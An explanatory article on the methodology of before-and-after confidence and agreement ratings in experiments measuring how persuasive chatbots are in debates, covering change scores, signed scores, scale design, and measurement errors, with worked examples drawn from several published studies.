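# Before-and-after confidence ratings in human-AI debate experiments: reliability, anchoring and what they can show

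## How a before-and-after rating works in a debate with a chatbot

A before-and-after rating is a simple way to measure whether a conversation has changed somebody's mind. A researcher asks a person a question and asks for a number showing how strongly they hold their answer, then asks for the number again after the conversation. Social scientists used this design to study speeches, advertisements and discussion groups long before chatbots existed. More recently, they have used it to measure how well large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, persuade people in debates. Many published figures on the persuasive power of AI are based on these pairs of numbers.

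The scale often runs from 1 to 5 and can measure either confidence or agreement. A confidence rating measures how sure a person is of their position, such as yes or no. An agreement rating measures how far a person agrees with a statement, so it shows both which side they take and how strongly. Some studies collect both ratings. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, asked people how much they agreed or disagreed with a proposal and, separately, how confident they were in that opinion.

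### From two ratings to a change score

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows the usual order. They recruited 266 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They randomly assigned each participant one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. The participant rated their agreement, wrote down a reason and rated their confidence. In two of the three groups, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued the opposite side. The debate lasted at least ten minutes, and the participant sent at least five messages. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again.

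A hypothetical participant, Ana, answers yes to the question about GPS trackers, with a confidence of 4 out of 5. The chatbot argues no. After ten minutes she answers yes again, but with a confidence of 3.

The researcher subtracts. The change score is the second rating minus the first, so Ana's is 3 − 4 = −1. (The subtraction only makes sense because she stayed with yes; confidence and position are different quantities.)

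Whether a change in rating counts as a success for the chatbot depends on which side it argued. Suppose two people rate their agreement with a statement. One hears the chatbot argue against it and drops from 4 to 3, while the other hears the chatbot argue for it and rises from 2 to 3. Both have moved one point towards the chatbot's side, but their average change is zero. Researchers therefore score a move towards the chatbot's side as positive and a move away as negative. Ana's −1 becomes +1 because the chatbot argued for no and she became less sure of yes.

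Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, wrote this step as a formula. Each agreement rating *A*, before and after the debate, stays the same if the participant's opponent argued for the statement and becomes 6 − *A* if the opponent argued against it. In the second case, a drop from 4 to 3 becomes a rise from 2 to 3. The formula assumes that opinions are symmetric around the neutral 3, so that disagreeing with a statement at 2 amounts to agreeing with its opposite at 4. That seems reasonable for most yes-or-no proposals.

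What a positive change in rating (a move towards the chatbot's side) means depends on how that side was chosen. Jiang and colleagues had their chatbot argue against whatever the participant had just said, so a positive change means that the participant moved away from their initial view. Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random, so a participant might have to argue against their own opinion while their opponent defended it. A positive change in that study means only that the participant moved towards the opponent's assigned side, which may have been the side they already favoured.

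For their main measure of human opinion, Jiang and colleagues reduced their nine-point scale to five points, then took the size of each change in agreement and ignored its direction. A person who moves one point towards the chatbot's position and a person who moves one point away from it both count as 1. This measures how much people's ratings change, not how far they move towards the chatbot's position.

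### What moved Ana's rating?

Ana's one-point fall looks like persuasion. But at least five things could have produced it:

- The chatbot made a good point about children's privacy, and Ana is now less sure than she was.
- Ana wavers between 3 and 4 on this question anyway, and the second asking happened to catch her at 3.
- Ana misread the second question as asking how convincing the chatbot had been, and gave it a middling mark.
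- Ana remembered that she had said 4 and picked the number next to it, without thinking the question through again.
- Ana guessed that the study was about persuasion and obliged the researcher with a little of it.

The change score is the same in every case, so Ana's two ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking her may not help much either, since she might not know.

Groups of people can do part of what a single person cannot. The researcher assigns participants at random, some to the debate and others to a comparison group, who give the same ratings but have a different conversation, or none. The treatment effect is the difference in outcome between the two. With change scores as the outcome, it is

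treatment effect = average change score in the debate group − average change score in the comparison group.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. Subtracting one group's change in rating from the other's therefore removes any influence that would have moved both groups equally. It may not remove the effect of politeness towards the researcher if what the researcher hopes to see is obvious only in the debate group.

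In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the second subtraction, of one group's average change from another's, more than doubled the measured shift. Some of the 820 participants debated another person and some debated GPT-4. In one of the GPT-4 groups, the model also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, with instructions to tailor its arguments accordingly. That group moved towards its opponent by an average of 0.14 points on the five-point scale, while the people who debated another person moved away from their opponent by an average of 0.22 points, a difference of 0.36 points. Individual changes had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.2 points in both groups, so many participants must have moved much further than the average, in one direction or the other.

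Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants in their debates partly persuaded themselves, because each wrote a case for the assigned side before reading the opponent's. If so, a before-and-after comparison without a second group would have understated how much GPT-4 persuaded them.

For its headline result, the working paper estimated the odds of a higher second rating, allowing for the first, rather than subtracting one from the other, because the step from 1 to 2 on such a scale may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. When GPT-4 had personal information about the participant, the odds that the participant would agree more with their opponent were 81.7 per cent higher than with a human debater. The later published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, has 900 participants and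 reports an increase of 81.2 per cent. Without personal information, the working paper's estimate was 21.3 per cent, small enough that it could be due to chance.

These results don't show how debating GPT-4 compares with not debating at all, because everyone in the study debated someone. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin points out that a chatbot's effect depends on what would have happened otherwise. The same chatbot may look harmful compared with talking to a sympathetic spouse, but harmless compared with spending the evening brooding alone.

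The comparison group in Jiang and colleagues' study is a case in point. Those participants read a fixed statement of the opposing view, could search the web, and had ten minutes to reflect. Their agreement ratings moved by 0.75 points on average, counting movement in either direction. The ratings of people who debated the ordinary chatbot moved by 0.87 points, and those of people whose chatbot knew personal details about them by 0.93. Someone who saw only the last figure might conclude that the chatbot had shifted opinion by nearly a point. Most of that movement happened without any chatbot conversation, and the paper's own conclusion is that human opinions barely shifted. (The paper gives the number of people in this analysis as 259, but its three groups add up to 249.)

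### De Wynter and Yuan's debates

Published figures for changed minds don't always come from a pair of ratings. An example is *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2026), which appeared in the *Findings* volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 conference. De Wynter and Yuan mainly wanted to know whether a model that debates well also understands the debate, so they first had to establish that the models debated well. The 2025 preprint describes the procedure.

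The debaters were volunteers who received a symbolic £5, and none was a professional debater. They knew they were facing a language model built for debating, and the researchers had told them it could sound very persuasive. Each chose a topic, preferably one they had a strong opinion about. Topics included legalising cannabis in Britain, whether cats are better than dogs, and whether northerners have less class than southerners.

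Ten of the debates were with ChatGPT. It refused to debate at first, so these sessions opened with a message saying it was a debater bot helping the user to practise. The other 28 were with GPT-4 Turbo, which purportedly also ran ChatGPT at the time, equipped with a formal dialogue model. The model's rules allow a speaker, at each turn, to assert something, ask a question, challenge the other side to justify a claim, withdraw, or demand that the other side resolve a contradiction. The chatbot identified the participant's position and took the opposite one. Before each reply, it noted the participant's apparent strategy and the strategy it would follow itself. It could also concede. Debates lasted ten to twelve turns on average. De Wynter and Yuan added 13 debates between two models, for a total of 51.

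After the debate, participants rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with it, how effective the AI was at debating and how persuasive it was. They also said who had won. A single question covered belief change: "Did your position change, doubled-down, or stayed the same after the debate?" The debaters didn't rate their opinion beforehand, so the figure for changed minds among them is the share who said afterwards that they had changed, not a difference between two ratings.

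The audience part of the study was closer to a before-and-after design. The researchers turned all the transcripts into audio, with two similar male voices, and played them to three groups of five paid listeners. Group A did not know that any speaker was an AI, Group B knew that one or both were but not which, and Group C knew exactly which were. Before each debate, the listeners answered "Do you agree that [topic]?" on a scale from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). Afterwards, they named a winner and said whether their position had changed completely, slightly or not at all. The preprint also compares the listeners' agreement before and after the debates, although the survey in its appendix includes the five-point question only beforehand.

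| Who answered | Basis | Said their position had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters against ChatGPT | 10 debates | 3% |
| Debaters against GPT-4 Turbo with dialogue rules | 28 debates | 11% |
| Listeners who did not know of any AI (Group A) | 5 people | 62.0% |
| Listeners who knew that one or both speakers were AI (Group B) | 5 people | 34.1% |
| Listeners who knew which speakers were AI (Group C) | 5 people | 34.9% |

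These percentages come from small groups. Eleven per cent of 28 participants is three people. Three per cent of ten is less than one person, so that figure must have some other base, which the preprint does not explain. Five listeners and 51 debates make 255 answers per audience group, and the three percentages fit that total. But these answers are much weaker evidence than answers from 255 different people, because one easily swayed listener would be counted many times. The preprint also does not describe randomly assigning people to opponents or audience groups. The gap between 62 and 34 per cent may well come from knowing about the AI, as de Wynter and Yuan believe, but it could also come from which five people were in Group A.

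The measures also give different results. Debaters rated the rule-equipped chatbot 3.8 out of 5 for persuasiveness, and 10 of the 28 conceded the debate to it, but only about three said their position had changed. Most of those who conceded apparently did not change their minds. Three participants ended more confident than before, especially where the model had failed to win. The survey question had an option for this, but a single percentage of changed positions leaves it out.

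The listeners' percentages appear to count slight and complete changes of mind together. In Group A the typical change was slight, and one comment from Group B reads "I did change my mind a bit about the benefits of capitalism". The preprint also states in one place that Groups B and C reported no change after the debates, which seems inconsistent with a third of their answers reporting one. Its appendix states only that they reported change much less often.

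De Wynter and Yuan attribute the gap between debaters and listeners to how each perceives a debate, since a participant is defending a view while a listener is only hearing one. Listeners often named the side they already agreed with as the winner, which De Wynter and Yuan had expected because the survey only asked for opinions. They used audio because they worried that a model's polished prose might impress people regardless of its arguments. In their limitations section, they add that they have little data because debates are expensive and complicated to collect and participants lose patience.

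De Wynter and Yuan also doubt what groups B and C mostly said, that the presence of an AI had not affected their choice of winner. They doubt it because the two groups agreed so little on who had won, scoring 0.37 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people don't agree very well about who wins a debate. Five professional annotators judged the same debates without knowing that any speaker was an AI, and their agreement on the winner was only 0.41.

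Debates also drifted from the statement in the survey. One began with whether it is wise for a couple to have children and ended up on overpopulation and extinction, so a listener could be won over by something said late in the debate without changing their mind about the original statement. The preprint also does not discuss whether anyone misread a scale, which does happen. In the discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a forum post about a chatbot that argues for taking the dangers of AI seriously, one of the chatbot's makers reported that some users gave it 0 out of 10 for changing their minds because they had already agreed with it.

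### Why researchers use ratings anyway

Researchers use before-and-after ratings largely because they keep costs down. Jiang and colleagues paid each participant $3 for a session of about 15 minutes, or roughly $800 for all 266 people. Salvi and colleagues paid £2.50 for a median of 16 minutes. A rating takes seconds. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, participants read the proposition, rated their agreement and said how much they had thought about the matter before, all within one minute. Researchers need far longer to read written answers, and they then have to decide what counts as a change of mind.

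Ratings also let researchers compare conversations. They can ask the same question of people who debated a person, people who debated GPT-4 and people who read a leaflet, then subtract one group's average from another's. With enough participants, they can compare many models and ways of training them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* covers 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, and reports that additional training and different instructions made models more persuasive by as much as 51 and 27 per cent respectively. Interviewing that many people at length would probably be impractical.

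Ratings also work on questions that have no correct answer. Answers to these questions can't be scored as a test, but people can still report how far they agree before and after the debate. Salvi and colleagues kept questions like whether the penny should stay in circulation and whether colleges should consider race in admissions. They excluded propositions that people could not argue without looking up data, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change.

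## Confidence and position are different quantities

Ana, the hypothetical participant who debated a chatbot about GPS trackers, kept her answer of yes while her confidence fell from 4 to 3. Suppose another participant, Ben, also starts at yes with a confidence of 4 but ends at no, the chatbot's position, with a confidence of 4. His change in confidence is 4 − 4 = 0, so a researcher with only the confidence ratings would conclude that the debate had a small effect on Ana and none on Ben.

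A confidence rating measures how sure a person is of the answer they are giving at the time. Ben rates his confidence 4 when he answers yes, and 4 again after he switches to no. The difference between the ratings is zero because he is as sure as he was before, so it doesn't show that he changed his answer.

### Four kinds of change

People's confidence can rise or fall whether or not they change their position. Ana kept her position but became less sure of it, which could be due to persuasion or ordinary wavering.

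Carla answers yes both times, but her confidence rises from 3 to 4. Perhaps the chatbot's case was weaker than she had expected, or she found better reasons for her own view while typing.

David goes from yes with confidence 4 to no with confidence 3. The debate may have persuaded him but left him with some doubts. Or he may waver on the question and have happened to give his less usual answer the second time, which would also explain the lower confidence, because people who waver tend to be less sure of that answer. In *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, Koriat and Adiv (2011) asked 41 Israeli students yes-or-no questions on topics such as the death penalty and legal abortion, and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The students answered the same questions seven times over two days, and nobody tried to persuade them. On topics where a student's answer varied,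 confidence averaged 59.8 for the more frequent answer and 44.9 for the rarer one.

Koriat and Adiv explain this with a model in which position and confidence come from the same few considerations. A person asked about the death penalty brings a handful of considerations to mind, at most seven in the simplified version, and goes with the majority. The more lopsided the majority, the more confident they are. Suppose 70 per cent of the considerations a person might think of favour yes. The chance that at least six out of seven favour yes is then about 33 per cent, and the chance that at least six favour no is 0.4 per cent. This person will sometimes answer no, but rarely with much confidence. If the model is roughly right, wavering could easily produce a hesitant switch but would seldom produce one like Ben's.

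Elif answers yes with a confidence of 3 before the debate and no with a confidence of 4 after it. The chatbot may have convinced her, or she may never have thought about GPS trackers before and only now has reasons for her answer. Her confidence rose by one point, as Carla's did, even though only Elif changed her answer.

### The signed score

A simple way to combine the two answers is to give the confidence rating a plus sign if the person says yes and a minus sign if they say no:

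signed score = + confidence for yes, − confidence for no.

Ana goes from +4 to +3, a change of −1. Ben goes from +4 to −4, a change of −8.

| Person | Before | After | Change in confidence | Change in signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes, 4 | yes, 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | yes, 4 | no, 4 | 0 | −8 |
| Carla | yes, 3 | yes, 4 | +1 | +1 |
| David | yes, 4 | no, 3 | −1 | −7 |
| Elif | yes, 3 | no, 4 | +1 | −7 |

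The signed score distinguishes Ana from David and Carla from Elif, which the change in confidence could not do. But it doesn't distinguish David from Elif, even though one became less confident and the other became more confident.

Confidence on this scale starts at 1, so scores run from −5 to −1 and from +1 to +5, with no zero. Dropping from yes, 2 to yes, 1 is a change of one point, but moving from yes, 1 to no, 1 is a change of two. Someone who barely leaned one way and now barely leans the other therefore has the same change in score as someone who fell from yes, 5 to yes, 3.

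A researcher could close the gap by subtracting 0.5 from each confidence rating before adding the sign. Every step then counts as one point, and Ben's change becomes −7. Subtracting 1 instead puts "yes, 1" and "no, 1" both at zero, so Ben's change becomes −6 and a switch between two barely held answers counts as no change. Ana's change is −1 in every version, so the choice matters only for people who switch.

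Crossing the middle of the scale should probably count for more than an ordinary step, at least where the opinion leads to a yes-or-no act. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter on the psychology of opinions, describe a study of American voters who rated congressional candidates from 1 (extremely against) to 9 (extremely in favour) and reported a few weeks later whom they had voted for. Voting differed little between ratings of 1 and 4, or between 6 and 9, but it differed a lot between 4 (slightly against) and 6 (slightly in favour). This supports a bigger step in the middle, but not a step of exactly two points. That size results from starting the confidence scale at 1.

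The signed score also places "yes, 4" and "no, 4" equally far from the middle. The formula that Salvi and colleagues used to reverse agreement ratings depends on the same assumption, which isn't obviously true. Tormala and Rucker cite several studies in which negative opinions were stronger than positive ones, that is, they lasted longer or had more influence on what people did, and several in which positive opinions were stronger. Because the evidence is mixed, there is no standard correction.

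A single agreement rating avoids some of this trouble. It takes one question, and because the scale has a midpoint, it is easy to see when a person changes sides. But the midpoint is ambiguous. Tormala and Rucker point out that a neutral answer can come from someone who doesn't care or from someone who cares a great deal and feels torn, and a debate might affect these two people differently.

Agreement also differs from a confidence rating with a plus or minus sign to show which side someone is on. Suppose Ana is completely sure that GPS trackers for children are a mildly good idea. She would rate her agreement 4 out of 5 and her confidence 5 out of 5, so her signed confidence score would put her at the far end of the scale, next to people who think every child should have a tracker. Tormala and Rucker report that people with more extreme opinions tend to be surer of them, but that the correlation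 is modest.

The signed score works only for debates with exactly two sides, and some debates have more. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) had students debate which of four diets was the best compromise between nutrition and the climate. Players texted in pairs for up to an hour. Some players were programs running on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which the students didn't know. Players earned one point for each person they converted and three for holding the most popular diet at the end. After each conversation, they chose a diet again and rated their confidence on a four-level scale.

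The students changed diet on 39 of 295 occasions after talking to another person, but on only 4 of 134 after talking to a program. Their confidence showed no statistically significant relation to whether they had just talked to a person or a program. If Flamino and colleagues had asked only about confidence, they would have missed the difference.

### Havin and Kleinman's experiment

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, recorded both position and confidence in an experiment conducted in Hebrew. They tested 20 yes-or-no questions about Israeli public policy on 46 people and kept the five that divided opinion most and drew the most confident answers. The topics were grants for companies that encourage working from home, higher child allowances, the courts' power over the executive, a tax on foods high in saturated fat, and building renewal when some flat owners object.

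In two preliminary experiments, 40 people discussed the questions in pairs on the messaging app Telegram, and 28 discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The participants who talked to each other changed 21 per cent of their answers, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who talked to the chatbot changed 23.6 per cent, and their confidence rose by 0.89 points. (The test for the chatbot group counts 150 answers, although 28 people answering five questions would give 140.)

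Havin and Kleinman randomly assigned the 200 participants in the main experiment to four groups of 50. Everyone answered the five questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Two groups then discussed the questions on Telegram, one with a person and the other with the chatbot. The other two groups read one paragraph per question, written either by a person or by the model. Participants knew in advance whether they were dealing with a person or a bot. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions and rated their confidence again.

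Havin and Kleinman gave the chatbot a random character, with a name and an occupation, and random opinions on the five questions, so it often agreed with the participant. They instructed it to be assertive, use examples and acknowledge counterarguments. A second model then shortened each message and rewrote it in the participant's style.

| What participants did | Answers changed | Rise in average confidence |
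|---|---|---|
| Talked with the chatbot | 19.2% | significant (p < 0.01) |
| Read the chatbot's paragraphs | 18.4% | not significant (p = 0.465) |
| Talked with a person | 23.6% | significant (p < 0.05) |
| Read a person's paragraphs | 21.2% | significant (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if chance were the only cause. Across the four groups, participants changed 206 of 1,000 answers. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, so neither the chatbot nor live conversation had a clear advantage.

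Confidence rose by about the same amount whether or not the person had switched sides (p = 0.928 for the difference). A participant who went from yes, 7 to yes, 8 and one who went from yes, 7 to no, 8 both count as a one-point rise in confidence, though their signed scores change by +1 and −15. Havin and Kleinman write that conversation "reinforces participants' certainty in their positions", whether or not their opinions change. That wording is misleading for the people who switched, because they took up a new position and were surer of it than they had been of the old one.

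The rise was also small, accounting for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Its statistical significance is probably overstated, because the tests for each group treat 250 answers from 50 people as if they came from 250 different people. Someone who gives higher ratings the second time will tend to do so on all five questions.

When Havin and Kleinman compared the groups directly, a model with the same rise in confidence in every group fitted the data better than one in which the rise differed. The experiment therefore doesn't support concluding from the table that conversation with a chatbot raises confidence but reading its paragraphs doesn't.

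We can't tell how much of this change the conversations caused, because no group answered the questions twice without encountering another view in between. Havin and Kleinman tested whether the share of changed answers was above zero, but a share can't fall below zero, and any wavering or careless clicking raises it. The useful comparison would have been with the share of answers that people change when nothing happens between the two askings.

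Koriat and Adiv's students give a rough idea of how much answers and confidence change when people see no arguments. About 6 per cent of their later answers differed from their first. Average confidence was 76.4 the first time, 76.1 the second and 77.9 the seventh, so it rose slightly over many repetitions but not between the first two. These figures suggest that most of Havin and Kleinman's changed answers, and perhaps the rise in confidence too, came from the conversations and texts. But the students were answering short questions about familiar controversies, and they may well have remembered their answers from half an hour earlier. People could easily be less consistent about the renewal of apartment buildings.

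Havin and Kleinman found that participants were more likely to change an answer if their partner had disagreed with it at the start, especially in live conversations and with the bot. They conclude that the conversations caused the changes, rather than the time between the questionnaires. This is good evidence that the partner's view mattered, particularly in the chatbot conversations, where the bot's opinions were random. The evidence is weaker for pairs of people, because a person with an unpopular opinion is more likely to meet someone who disagrees, and Koriat and Adiv found that people hold unpopular opinions with less confidence.

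The check also can't show how many answers would have changed without a partner, because people whose partner agreed with them may have kept answers they would otherwise have changed. People who read the bot's paragraphs and found that it agreed with them were an exception, since they did not consistently keep their answers.

### Why arguing can make people surer

People can come out of an argument more confident than they went in. Psychologists who study attitude certainty, their term for how sure people are of an opinion, think that those who don't change sides draw a conclusion from how they coped with the attack. Someone who has held out against a strong case may reason that their opinion must be a good one.

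In 2002 experiments summarised in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023), the psychologists Tormala and Petty asked people to argue against a message that went against their opinion. Some participants believed that the message contained compelling reasons, and others that its reasons were weak. Both groups ended up with similar opinions, but Tormala and Petty reported that certainty rose among those who thought they had resisted compelling reasons and stayed the same among the others.

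In one of two further tests in the 2023 paper, 241 American students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients all read the same three arguments against it. Half had been told beforehand that these were the strongest arguments on that side, and half that they were the weakest. The students wrote down their thoughts and then received a fake computer analysis of them. Some read that they had refuted the message very well, with a score of 9 out of 10. Among these students, certainty averaged 7.0 on a nine-point scale for those who believed the arguments were strong and 6.1 for those who believed they were weak. The two groups' opinions on drug testing did not differ significantly.

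Other students got the same score of 9 for supporting their own opinion rather than refuting the message, and the supposed strength of the arguments made no difference to their certainty. A second experiment, with 287 students and a proposal that they work for their university, found the same pattern with a smaller gap, 6.9 against 6.4. The paper reports both gaps as 0.53 standard deviations, but its averages and spreads for the second give about 0.34. Students who thought they had refuted strong arguments were also more willing to defend their opinion in public or sign a petition for it.

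Neither experiment had a group that faced no attack, and neither measured certainty beforehand. The gap could therefore come from strong arguments making people surer, from weak ones making them less sure, or from both.

In other experiments, resisting an attack raised certainty when people thought carefully about it and when it came from an expert, but not when they gave it little thought or the source knew little. People who believed they had argued badly became less certain without changing their minds, and they were easier to persuade the next time. So Ana's lower rating could mean that she thought she had argued badly, whatever she thought of the chatbot's arguments.

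A chatbot with a reputation for being persuasive seems well suited to producing the rise in confidence. This might explain the three debaters in de Wynter and Yuan's study who ended up more confident, although three people are too few to conclude much from.

In Havin and Kleinman's experiment, resistance can explain at most part of the rise in confidence. It could explain the rise among people who met disagreement and kept their answer, but confidence rose just as much among people who switched answers and so did not resist.

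### Knowing what you think and thinking you are right

One likely source of the remaining rise is that confidence in an opinion can mean two things. In 2007 Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker separated attitude clarity, the sense of knowing what one's opinion is, from attitude correctness, the sense that the opinion is right. The 2023 paper measured both. A question about clarity asks how certain people are that they know their "true attitude on this topic", and one about correctness asks how certain they are that it is "the correct attitude to have".

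Petrocelli and colleagues found that stating an opinion repeatedly made people clearer about it, while learning that others shared it made them surer that it was correct. Both could happen in a discussion on Telegram. Participants who kept their answer had stated it at least twice, and many had a partner who agreed. Those who switched to their partner's side had someone agreeing with them by the end, which might explain why their confidence rose too. Havin and Kleinman asked only one confidence question per answer, so their data can't show whether either effect occurred.

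A debate can even make someone clearer about her view but less sure that it is right, and a single confidence rating cannot separate these changes. Arguing with the chatbot might help Ana work out that she favours trackers for young children but not for teenagers, and also leave her less certain that she is right. Her rating would then depend on whether she took the question to be about clarity or certainty.

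People who are clear about what they think are usually also sure that they are right. In the 2023 experiments, answers to the clarity and correctness questions were consistent enough for the researchers to average them into one score. But the two can differ in how well they predict behavior. In two studies reported in *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style*, people who were surer that their opinion was correct tended to send more competitive messages in a conflict over differing opinions, while being clear about their opinion did not predict this.

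## How people read the scale, and how they misread it

Krosnick and Presser (2009), in a handbook chapter on questionnaires, describe how a careful respondent answers a question: she works out what it means, searches her memory for anything relevant, combines what she finds into a judgement, and chooses the option that fits best. Ana can go wrong at any of these steps when she rates her confidence 4 out of 5, and in a before-and-after design she goes through all of them twice.

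### From the question to a judgement

Many studies ask people whether they agree with a statement, because such questions are easy to write. DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, drew on 88 publications about rating scales. Agree-disagree questions take more effort to answer, and some people tend to agree with whatever the statement says. Questions whose options describe the quality being measured, such as "How good or bad is your health?", gave better measurements. "How confident are you in your answer?" is a question of this kind, which is a point in favour of confidence ratings. A habit of agreeing distorts a change score less than a single rating, since people probably bring the same habit to the before and after ratings.

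Small wording choices can matter too. After the debate, Jiang and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their "updated opinion", a phrase that presumes they had updated it.

Even someone who understands the question may not have a definite judgement to report. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, discuss two ways this happens. Some people have no opinion but feel they ought to have one, so they pick an answer more or less at random. Others have an opinion that covers a range of the scale. Ana might be comfortable with anything from 3 to 4, but the form accepts only one number.

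### Numbers and labels

Researchers usually use reliability to judge how many numbers a rating scale should offer. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. One way to estimate it is to ask the same people again later and see how closely the two sets of answers correlate.

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, mostly students at Leicester, rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they knew, such as promptness. Each person rated the same five aspects on eleven different scales, and 129 of them repeated all the ratings one to three weeks later.

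| Points on the scale | Correlation between the two occasions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 0.92 |
| 101 (0 to 100) | 0.90 |

The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with six to ten points, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with eight or nine. The five-point scale didn't differ significantly from any other. People answered the same questions on eleven scales in one questionnaire, which may have made them unusually consistent, so ordinary ratings are probably less reliable than these.

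Other studies also suggest that five points is slightly too few. In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), 1,358 students answered personality questions with two to eleven options, or by marking a line. Precision was lower with two to five options and did not improve beyond six. In a simulation in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, the best number was between four and seven. But DeCastellarnau's review also includes several studies that found no difference, so a researcher who uses five points instead of seven probably doesn't lose much.

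Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 questions from American surveys that interviewed the same people three times. Among ordinary rating scales, reliability generally rose from three points up to seven, and seven and nine were about equal. Questions with only two options did surprisingly well. Alwin and Krosnick suspect that people report which side they are on more reliably than how strongly they feel. This supports asking for position first and confidence second. DeCastellarnau cites two studies in which asking for direction first and strength second gave better measurements than a single rating scale.

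Labels may matter more than the number of points. On a scale labelled only at the ends, a participant has to decide what 4 means, and may decide differently the second time. Alwin and Krosnick found an average reliability of 0.78 for fully labelled seven-point scales and 0.57 for those labelled only at the ends. The gap is large, but it rests on five fully labelled questions and eight labelled only at the ends, which also differed in topic. Most of the studies in DeCastellarnau's review also favour labelling every point, although two found the opposite.

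People can read the middle of a scale in different ways. On a form with no "don't know" option, a 3 out of 5 for agreement can mean "don't know", indifference or mixed feelings. The middle of a confidence scale is even harder to interpret, because confidence runs from none to complete and has no natural neutral point. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless labelled the middle of their confidence scale "Neutral", between "Not at all confident" and "Extremely confident". One participant might read this as fairly sure and another as having no view. Höhne and Krebs (2020) found that a middle option that doesn't match its scale causes small but significant shifts in average answers. Much of such a shift should cancel out when before and after ratings use the same scale, provided people read it the same way both times.

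A scale from 0 to 100 looks more precise than it is. People tend to round to multiples of 5, which leaves about 21 numbers in regular use. Someone whose confidence slips from 72 to 69 may well answer 70 both times. Researchers often present such scales as sliders and must choose where the marker starts. DeCastellarnau found only one study of this, in which people skipped more questions and gave more biased answers when the marker started in the middle or on the right than when it started on the left. A marker in the middle also makes it hard to tell a considered 50 from a slider that nobody touched. If the second slider starts at the person's first answer, they see that answer again, which could bias the second rating towards it.

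### Ceilings and coarse scales

A person who starts at 5 out of 5 can become more confident, but their rating can't go any higher. This is called a ceiling effect. Suppose 50 people start at 4 and 50 at 5, and a debate makes all of them one step more confident. The first 50 rise to 5 and the others stay at 5, so the average rise is 0.5 points instead of 1.

*Designing questionnaires*, a healthcare survey with 2,400 respondents, illustrates how much a short scale can hide. When a question about nurses had three labelled options, 80 per cent of answers were in the top category, but only 48 per cent were at the top of a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was much smaller with four options. On one such question, 73 per cent chose the top label, and 67 per cent chose 10 on the 0 to 10 scale.

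Ceiling effects matter most when a researcher wants to know whether debating makes people more confident. Participants tended to answer Havin and Kleinman's questions confidently, which left their ratings less room to rise, so the small increase in confidence may be an underestimate. Salvi and colleagues had a different version of this problem, because some of their participants already agreed with their opponent's position as strongly as the scale allowed and so could not move closer to it.

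A coarse scale can also hide small changes that stay within the range one point covers. If people had an exact confidence between 0 and 100, and each point on a 1-to-5 scale covered 20 of those units, a 4 would run from 60 to 80. If a debate then lowered everyone's confidence by 5 units, someone who fell from 75 to 70 would answer 4 both times, but someone who fell from 62 to 57 would drop from 4 to 3.

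If everyone's confidence falls by 5 units and each point on the rating scale covers a 20-unit band, the effect on the ratings depends on where people start. If they are spread evenly across each band, a quarter of them cross a boundary and the average rating falls by 0.25 points. That average is correct, because 5 units are a quarter of a band, but the individual ratings make it look as if a few people changed a lot and most not at all. If nearly everyone starts around 70, almost nobody crosses a boundary, and even the average shows almost no change.

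Jiang and colleagues merged their nine-point scale into five points after the fact: 1 and 2 became 1, 3 and 4 became 2, 5 became 3, 6 and 7 became 4, and 8 and 9 became 5. Of the eight possible moves between neighbouring points on the original scale, four now count as no change, such as 9 to 8, and four count as a full point, such as 8 to 7. Merging points can only remove nuance, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as a way to capture "more nuanced and reliable shifts".

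### Reading the scale backwards

Some people take 1 as the highest rating. It's an easy mistake, since 1 is the best position in a ranking and the top mark in German schools. On a 1-to-5 scale, people who read it backwards record an intended rating of *r* as 6 − *r*.

Suppose a debate truly lowers everyone's confidence from 4 to 3, but 10 per cent of people read the scale backwards both times. They report 2 and then 3, a rise of one point. The average change is

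0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8,

when it should be −1.0. More generally, if a share *m* of participants reads the scale backwards both times, the average change shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*m*. A comparison group doesn't repair this. If the mistake is equally common there, its average change shrinks by the same factor, and so does the difference between the groups.

Reading the scale backwards only once does something worse, because it creates change where there was none. Suppose that none of 100 people changes their mind, but five of them, all truly at 5, reverse the second rating. Each goes from 5 to 1, so the average change is

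5 × (−4) ÷ 100 = −0.20.

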